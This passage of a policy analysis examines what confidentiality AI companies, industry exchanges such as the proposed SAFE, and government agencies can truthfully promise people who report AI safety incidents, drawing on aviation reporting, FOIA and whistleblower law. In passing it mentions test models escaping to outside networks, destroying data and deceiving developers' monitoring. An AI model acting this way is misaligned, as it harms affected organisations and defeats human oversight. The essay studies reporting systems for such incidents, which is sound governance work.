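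The survey covered meetings, where everyone can see who is speaking, so it does not show how many of these people would use a confidential channel. It does suggest that such a channel would have to protect them from blacklisting and lost equity. Employers impose both, so an exemption that keeps a report from journalists would not prevent either.

AIWI interviewed current and former staff of leading AI companies for its 2025 *Call on AI Companies*. Many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting channels. One interviewee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". The interviews can't show how common such distrust is, because AIWI campaigns for better whistleblowing policies and people with complaints may be more willing to talk to it.

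AIWI and Coventry University have also developed an anonymous survey, open to staff at six companies, that asks about barriers to speaking up and where people would take a concern. Respondents do not have to name their employer, so AIWI must check that they are genuine in other ways, such as by asking questions that only insiders could answer. An agency that accepts anonymous safety reports also has to check that reporters are genuine without knowing who they are.

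*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers in 15 industries. Half first reported inside their organisation and half outside it, but over 80% of their last reports went outside. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation.

Only four of the 30 whistleblowers reported anonymously. Beri and Baker attribute this partly to their sample, since whistleblowers are more likely to become famous if the press can name them. The sample also leaves out people who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, so it cannot show whether confidentiality would have persuaded them to report.

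### Nine industries, seven choices

Wei and Heim used seven features to compare American reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or accountability for harm |
| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, staff or governments |
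| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What happens afterwards | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action |

NASA's system is voluntary and confidential, and is meant for learning. In most mandatory systems for companies, they report to a regulator, usually openly or confidentially rather than anonymously.

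Wei and Heim conclude that the right approach to anonymity depends on who is reporting and what they fear. People often stay silent for fear of being identified, and this fear persists even in anonymous systems. A lack of confidentiality may also change which kinds of incident people report. But anonymous reports can be less reliable, and investigators may be unable to ask follow-up questions.

They also found advantages in giving reports to a body that does not regulate the industry. People who file reports may trust it more because it can't punish them. It also has less reason than a regulator to discourage reports that make the regulator look bad. But a regulator can force a company to fix the problem.

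The comparison is a review of cases and existing research, so it is better evidence of which designs are common than of which ones work. Wei and Heim chose the systems deliberately, covered only the United States, and did not weigh the overall costs and benefits of incident reporting. They also excluded whistleblowing, so their findings apply better to the engineer's report of a near miss than to her complaint about managers.

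### What secrecy costs

When reports are secret, the public cannot check what officials did with them. If an agency received ten warnings about the same fault and ignored them all, only the agency would know. The Dutch broadcasters who asked about flight MH17 faced this problem.

Keeping reports from enforcers also removes a deterrent. According to research that Wei and Heim cite, laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care. Unlike the Danish and NASA figures, this is an estimate of harm prevented. But it concerns mandatory reports by companies, and employees might not volunteer reports that would go to enforcers.

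Confidentiality can deprive victims of evidence. Suppose the engineer's model had destroyed research data at the university. Her two pages might be the best record of what the company knew the next morning, and a privilege like the one in the patient safety act could keep them out of the university's lawsuit. The university could still question her, but she might remember much less by then.

Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that taking part in a reporting scheme would help a company prove in court that it had acted reasonably. If the reports were also privileged, the company could cite its participation while withholding reports showing what it had ignored.

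Companies would also have a reason to put damaging facts into the protected channel. Florida's highest court refused to let a hospital do this with records that state law required it to keep. But even without protection, victims may not get the evidence, because companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately write less down, as Wei and Heim note. A privilege that covers only documents written for the reporting scheme limits companies' ability to shield damaging facts but does little to stop them from writing less down.

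Finally, outsiders may repeat mistakes that insiders already understand. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines. Six weeks later, on December 1, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crash led to the creation of NASA's system.

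Public-records laws can also stop a warning, such as a report of a confusing airport sign, from reaching the people who could act on it. At a 2026 Senate hearing, the head of an association of airport executives said, without giving figures, that airlines and others sometimes withheld safety information from airports because airports are subject to those laws. His association wants Congress to restrict what airports can release, according to AVweb's *The Close Calls We Don't Talk About*.

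### Can the lessons be public if the reports are not?

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, proposes in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that reports stay confidential and their lessons be made public. He was responding to the Linux Foundation's proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which AI organisations would share security failures. He worries that if lessons stay among SAFE's members, other developers will keep making mistakes the members already understand. Exceptions would be narrow, documented, reviewable and temporary, and the organisation that had the incident could not decide alone whether to publish.

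Aviation reporting systems share lessons without naming the people who reported them. Anyone can search NASA's de-identified reports or read its monthly newsletter. Denmark's aviation authority publishes an anonymised annual report. Since 2004, that report has included the authority's analysis and what it did in response. If United's near miss had gone into such a system, TWA's pilots could have read about it without learning the United crew's names.

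Publishing lessons does much less to reduce the other drawbacks of confidentiality. A database of anonymous accounts would not show the university's lawyers what the engineer's employer knew, and an agency that ignored a warning could leave that out of its annual report. NASA does not verify the reports in its database, according to *ASRS Database Online*, so although readers can learn what might go wrong, they cannot rely on any one account. An outside auditor with access to the original reports could check the agency's conduct without publishing them.

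Anonymity is also harder to preserve in AI than in aviation because there are so few frontier developers. If an agency delayed publishing a lesson to protect the reporter, other developers would remain exposed to the same hazard in the meantime.

### Pilots have radar above them

Pilots have a selfish reason to report, because a prompt report to NASA can spare them a penalty for a mistake that a controller may already have seen on radar. Accascina once filed a report after clipping the corner of controlled airspace. Denmark's law creates a similar incentive, because if a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is protected only if he reports it too.

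Such protection is worth more when someone else is likely to notice the mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that a violation carries a $10,000 penalty. If the authorities have a 60% chance of detecting it without a report, immunity is worth $6,000 on average. If the chance is only 5%, immunity is worth $500, and the person may prefer to say nothing. AI developers are closer to the second case because they hold most of the evidence about what happens in their tests.

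Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, objected that air traffic controllers can see aircraft without anyone filing a report, while a body that relied on AI companies to volunteer evidence would have no similar leverage. He also doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after the summer's escapes. Accascina called it a "very good point" and replied that SAFE would at least create a common system of record.

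Outsiders catch some AI incidents, but only those that reach their systems. Hugging Face detected the July break-in before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. If a model deceives its developer's monitoring program during training, however, the evidence may exist only in the developer's logs. The university in the engineer's case might have noticed a stranger listing its files, but it could not have known that the engineer's colleague had loosened a network rule.

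Aviation's overlapping records also let researchers estimate how much goes unreported. Wei and Heim cite a study that calculated that the FAA's reporting systems captured 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. At least ten sources besides the main one contributed reports. A similar estimate for AI near misses would require access to several developers' internal records.

AI engineers are also in a different position from pilots, who usually report their own mistakes to avoid a government penalty. An engineer reports a model's behaviour and perhaps a colleague's mistake, and she mainly fears her employer, so immunity from a regulator would do little for her. Pilots also have unions, which help run some of the airlines' reporting programmes, while the AI industry has almost none. Wei and Heim add that competition may make AI companies reluctant to share what they learn, and that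 a close partnership between developers and a regulator could lead the regulator to serve the industry's interests.

Independent testers could provide some of the outside evidence that radar provides in aviation. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to recommend ways to put external safety evaluators in AI companies and to extend mandatory reports to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The recommendations, released on November 18, call for independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

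Newsom has signed laws creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, but the testing requirement would need new legislation. A tester with access to the logs could find the engineer's near miss even if she said nothing. That possibility would also give her employer more reason to report it first.

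## What can an employer or agency truthfully promise its reporters?

An employer can truthfully promise to limit who reads a report inside the company, and to withhold the reporter's name unless the law requires disclosure. Only an organisation that never learned the name, or has lawfully destroyed its record of it, can promise more. Most AI companies don't mention these limits on confidentiality in what they publish.

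### What AI companies promise

In its first published policy, OpenAI (2024) promised to treat concerns confidentially "to the extent possible" and forbade staff to try to identify anyone who used its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line. In the current version, OpenAI (2026) promises to share what a reporter provides, including names, "only with a limited number of people on a strict need-to-know basis". It also says it has no access to metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter. The main text no longer includes the ban on trying to identify people who use the hotline.

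The newer wording sounds firmer, but it has no exception for legal demands for staff outside the EU, so OpenAI could not keep it literally if a court ordered the company to produce a report. In an appendix for EU countries, OpenAI promises not to reveal a reporter's identity without her consent "except where disclosure is required by law", and to warn her first where the law allows. The exception makes the promise weaker but believable, and the warning would give her time to find a lawyer. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists the lack of a consent rule for other countries among the policy's remaining gaps.

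Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three internal channels, one of them anonymous and meant for breaches of the company's safety framework, "with confidentiality protections in place". Anthropic has since published a policy on such breaches, according to AIWI. Google lets staff write anonymously to its parent company's audit committee about senior executives but encourages them to give their names. Its code of conduct does not promise confidentiality where it explains how to report.

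AIWI found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published whistleblowing policies as of January 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) had also found none from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Some companies answered questions for the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) about their unpublished rules.

| Company | Anonymous reports | Confidentiality for people who give their names | Contract clauses that could deter safety disclosures |
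|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, with technical protection | Yes | Yes, but only for public disclosure |
| Anthropic | Yes, with technical protection | Yes | None |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, with technical protection | Not claimed | Yes, but only for public disclosure |
| xAI | Yes, but no technical protection specified | Not claimed | No answer |

These are the companies' own accounts, and a company with a good policy can still have a bad record. Reviewers for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Meta's policy reasonable marks but thought the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermined those marks.

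Staff may also be unable to enforce the promises in a company's policy. AIWI warns that an internal policy usually creates no legal rights, because American technology companies reserve the power to dismiss people at will. It also notes that OpenAI doesn't rule out claiming attorney–client privilege over its discussions of a report. Confidentiality might then hurt an employee who sued for retaliation, because the company could withhold the messages that showed why it punished her.

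A large developer could give its confidentiality promise more force by putting it in the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to follow. Each breach of the framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million, according to METR's *Frontier AI Regulations*. The Attorney General would have to bring the case, though, and the company could argue that the promise had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

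### What employers cannot make staff keep secret

Employers that promise confidentiality often ask for secrecy in return, and the law limits how much they can ask for. Rule 21F-17, which the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2011, bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to impede such a report breaks the rule. The rule makes an exception for certain privileged communications with lawyers.

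The SEC's first case under the rule concerned the internal reporting system at KBR, an engineering contractor. KBR had made witnesses in some internal investigations sign a statement that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the interview without the legal department's approval. KBR paid $130,000 in 2015, although the SEC knew of nobody the statement had stopped from coming forward. In 2023 the SEC penalised Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, for exit agreements in which departing staff gave up any whistleblower award. The rule therefore applies to private developers too.

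In a July 2024 complaint, filed after the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, the SEC was asked to investigate the company's non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms (Luskin, 2024). OpenAI has since said that its ban on revealing trade secrets is "subject to the right to make protected disclosures". Under its 2026 policy, staff may go to an outside authority without telling the company first.

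Rule 21F-17 covers only securities law, so the engineer whose test model reached a university's network could use it only if the near miss suggested a breach of that law. It might if her employer had assured investors that its test models could not reach the internet. Federal law would then also forbid the SEC to disclose anything likely to reveal who she was, until it had to show the evidence to a defendant in a public proceeding. The statute expressly qualifies under FOIA's Exemption 3, which makes this one of the firmest promises an American agency can give. However, the same statute gives no protection from retaliation to someone who reports only to her employer, as the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018).

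Two other laws limit contracts. Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to people who confidentially reveal a secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. SB 53 bars developers from using a contract or policy to prevent covered employees from making the disclosures it protects. Neither law covers a leak to a journalist. An employer that asks an interviewee for discretion should tell her in the same document that she remains free to go to the authorities. KBR made the mistake of leaving that out.

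### Channels that survive a court order

A company cannot disclose a reporter's name if it never had it, but anonymous channels make follow-up harder. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warns users of its helpline that it cannot contact anonymous reporters, who have to check back themselves. OpenAI's Integrity Line lets investigators send questions while the reporter stays anonymous, which helps only if she returns to read them. Investigators also can't tell whether an anonymous reporter was in a position to know what she describes.

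Anonymity can also hurt a reporter who later sues over retaliation, because her employer will answer that it did not know who wrote the report. A receipt code that only she holds would let her prove she wrote it when she chose to, though it would not stop her manager from guessing that she did.

A channel can instead collect the name and later get rid of it, as NASA does when it returns the identity strip of a safety report to the pilot who filed it. For AI reports, an intake officer could give each report a number, keep the name in a separate file and pass on only the numbered text. Investigators would have two weeks to send questions through the officer, who would then delete the file. These reports would be more credible than anonymous ones, because the officer can confirm that the writer works on the system the report describes. But a subpoena that arrives during the two weeks would reach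 the name, and once the file is deleted, nobody can ask the writer anything further. The scheme is also poorly suited to a company, whose email servers and backups may hold copies that the officer doesn't know about.

An outside intermediary solves that problem only if the employer doesn't control it. In a lawsuit, a company must produce the documents within its control, which usually include those a contractor stores for it. A commercial hotline that works for the employer therefore offers little protection from a court order. An independent charity can refuse the employer's requests but would still have to obey a court order. The best-protected intermediary is the engineer's own lawyer, because the privilege over what she tells him belongs to her, and he can pass on the warning without naming her. She would have to pay him, and investigators' questions would take longer to reach her.

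Sending company information outside can also cost a reporter her job. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It had accused them of giving confidential information to "a third-party AI safety organization", according to a *Wall Street Journal* account relayed in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers warned that staff might now speak less openly. Colleagues deciding whether to trust a channel cannot check either side's account. AIWI offers a more cautious route, Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders question outside experts anonymously without revealing confidential information.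 The experts never see the evidence, so they can judge only the question.

The remaining option is to limit how long the employer keeps reporters' names. If it routinely deletes them after 30 days, it will have lawfully deleted a name before a preservation demand arrives on day 40, but a demand on day 20 would require it to keep the name for as long as the demand lasts. The duty to preserve can begin earlier, once a company reasonably expects an investigation or lawsuit. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* warns developers of this now that New York's attorney general has opened a confidential portal for AI workers. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime.

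A deletion schedule therefore protects people who report small hazards much better than people who report serious ones, because a serious incident makes the company expect a lawsuit from the first day. Staff cannot safely use disappearing messages instead. OpenAI lists both using unapproved communication channels and failing to keep records under a legal hold as misconduct.

### Two industry exchanges

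On August 4, 2026, the Linux Foundation published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential system for learning from AI security incidents and near misses, with NASA's reporting system as a precedent. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations, produced the draft, and Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance at the time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

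Members would include developers, companies that deploy AI, cloud providers and independent researchers, so an employee would normally report through her employer. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists the events that members would have to report, including an AI system accessing someone else's system without authorisation, a breach of confidential information, and certain near misses. Members would have to report an event even if their staff believed that the target was a simulation.

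| Step under the SAFE draft | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Tell the affected organisation | As soon as possible |
| Tell customers about a credible data exposure | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a confidential report | 4 business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | 30 days |
| Give an update on repairs | 90 days |

The public report is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", according to Cybersecurity Dive, so a member's lawyers could delay it.

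The Linux Foundation promises in its announcement to respect members' existing legal obligations, but does not mention subpoenas. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* quotes a clause from the draft, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and concludes that a plaintiff could use discovery to obtain the records that members preserve for SAFE. That is almost certainly right, because no privilege covers those records. Axios likewise found no formal safe harbour for companies that disclose.

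Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's system, and he compared the software around an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder. But NASA collects what people are willing to tell it, while SAFE's members would preserve prompts, agents' actions, permissions and credentials. Those records don't depend on anyone's candour, so SAFE could learn a good deal without promising individuals anything. However, they would not show that managers had been rushing the tests, and they might well identify the person who loosened a network rule.

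The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 agreement is narrower, since its three categories of shared information do not expressly include incidents. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists autonomy and offensive hacking among the "capabilities of concern" it covers. The Future of Life Institute calls the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear. The Forum's public description does not mention subpoenas, deadlines or reporters' names. The Forum later argued that sharing should not trigger reporting duties, but that argument concerns regulators and would not keep a shared document out of a lawsuit.

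### The engineer's near miss, by four routes

The engineer could send her two-page report on the near miss by any of four routes. The likely answers below are analysis, not legal advice, and courts have not decided most of these points for AI reports.

| Route | Public-records request | Discovery | Subpoena or legislative demand | Duty to report or publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal channel | Fails, unless an agency has a copy | The company must probably produce the pages | The company must probably produce them | Probably none |
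| Industry exchange, on SAFE's terms | Fails against the exchange, but may reach a public body's copy | Reaches the exchange and the company | Reaches both | Prompt notice to the university, and perhaps a public report within 30 days |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | The office can probably withhold the report | A judge weighs secrecy against need | The office may have to share it with other authorities | Probably none |
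| Federal agency with no special statute | Partial release, without her name | A federal judge may have to decide | FOIA's exemptions do not stop Congress | Probably none |

An employer can promise a staff member who reports internally that a small, named team will read her report, that nobody will identify her to the colleague it concerns, and that her name will not appear in any filing the company makes voluntarily. It must add that a court, an attorney general or a congressional committee may compel it to hand over the report. Neither attorney–client privilege nor a privilege for self-criticism is likely to protect the report, and leaving her name off would not keep it out of a lawsuit. The employer can also promise to warn her before handing it over, where the law allows, and to ask for a protective order that limits who sees her name.

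**The industry exchange.** Under the SAFE draft, her near miss would count as unauthorised access to another organisation's system. If her employer belonged to the exchange and she filed on a Tuesday morning, the employer's confidential report would be due by the following Monday. The university would hear earlier and could begin its own inquiry. The draft invites government agencies as observers. If an official took away a copy of a report, a journalist could request it from that agency. A publicly owned utility that joined SAFE could create the same problem under state law.

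The exchange can truthfully promise to accept only reports from which the member has removed names, not to knowingly publish identifying details, and to tell the member about a subpoena where the law allows. It cannot promise to keep the event secret, because it exists to tell others about such events. Her employer should therefore write a new account for the exchange instead of sending her pages.

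SB 53's exemption doesn't cover the reporter's near miss, so California's Office of Emergency Services would rely on the Public Records Act's exemption for complaints. The office could promise to claim every exemption it believes applies, to keep her name from her employer unless the law requires otherwise, and to seek written confidentiality terms before passing the letter on. Its invitation to submit reports "confidentially" would be more accurate if it mentioned court orders and the limits of the complaints exemption.

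Suppose an AI company's employee sends a safety report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency. Exemptions 4 and 6 of the Freedom of Information Act would probably protect the technical details and her name, but not her opinion of her managers. Officials might also consult her employer before releasing its technical details, which would reveal that somebody had reported. The Privacy Act, which restricts the release of personal records, would further protect her name only if the agency retrieved its files by reporters' names, which a carefully designed reporting channel would not do.

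A litigant would normally have to request the agency's copy under the agency's regulations, then challenge any refusal before a federal judge. The agency could truthfully promise the reporter that it will withhold her name as far as the law permits, remove details she marks as identifying if an exemption covers them, and warn her before release where it can. It should also tell her that it may have to make the rest public. If she wants more protection than that, her lawyer should send the letter without her name, before anyone at the agency learns it.
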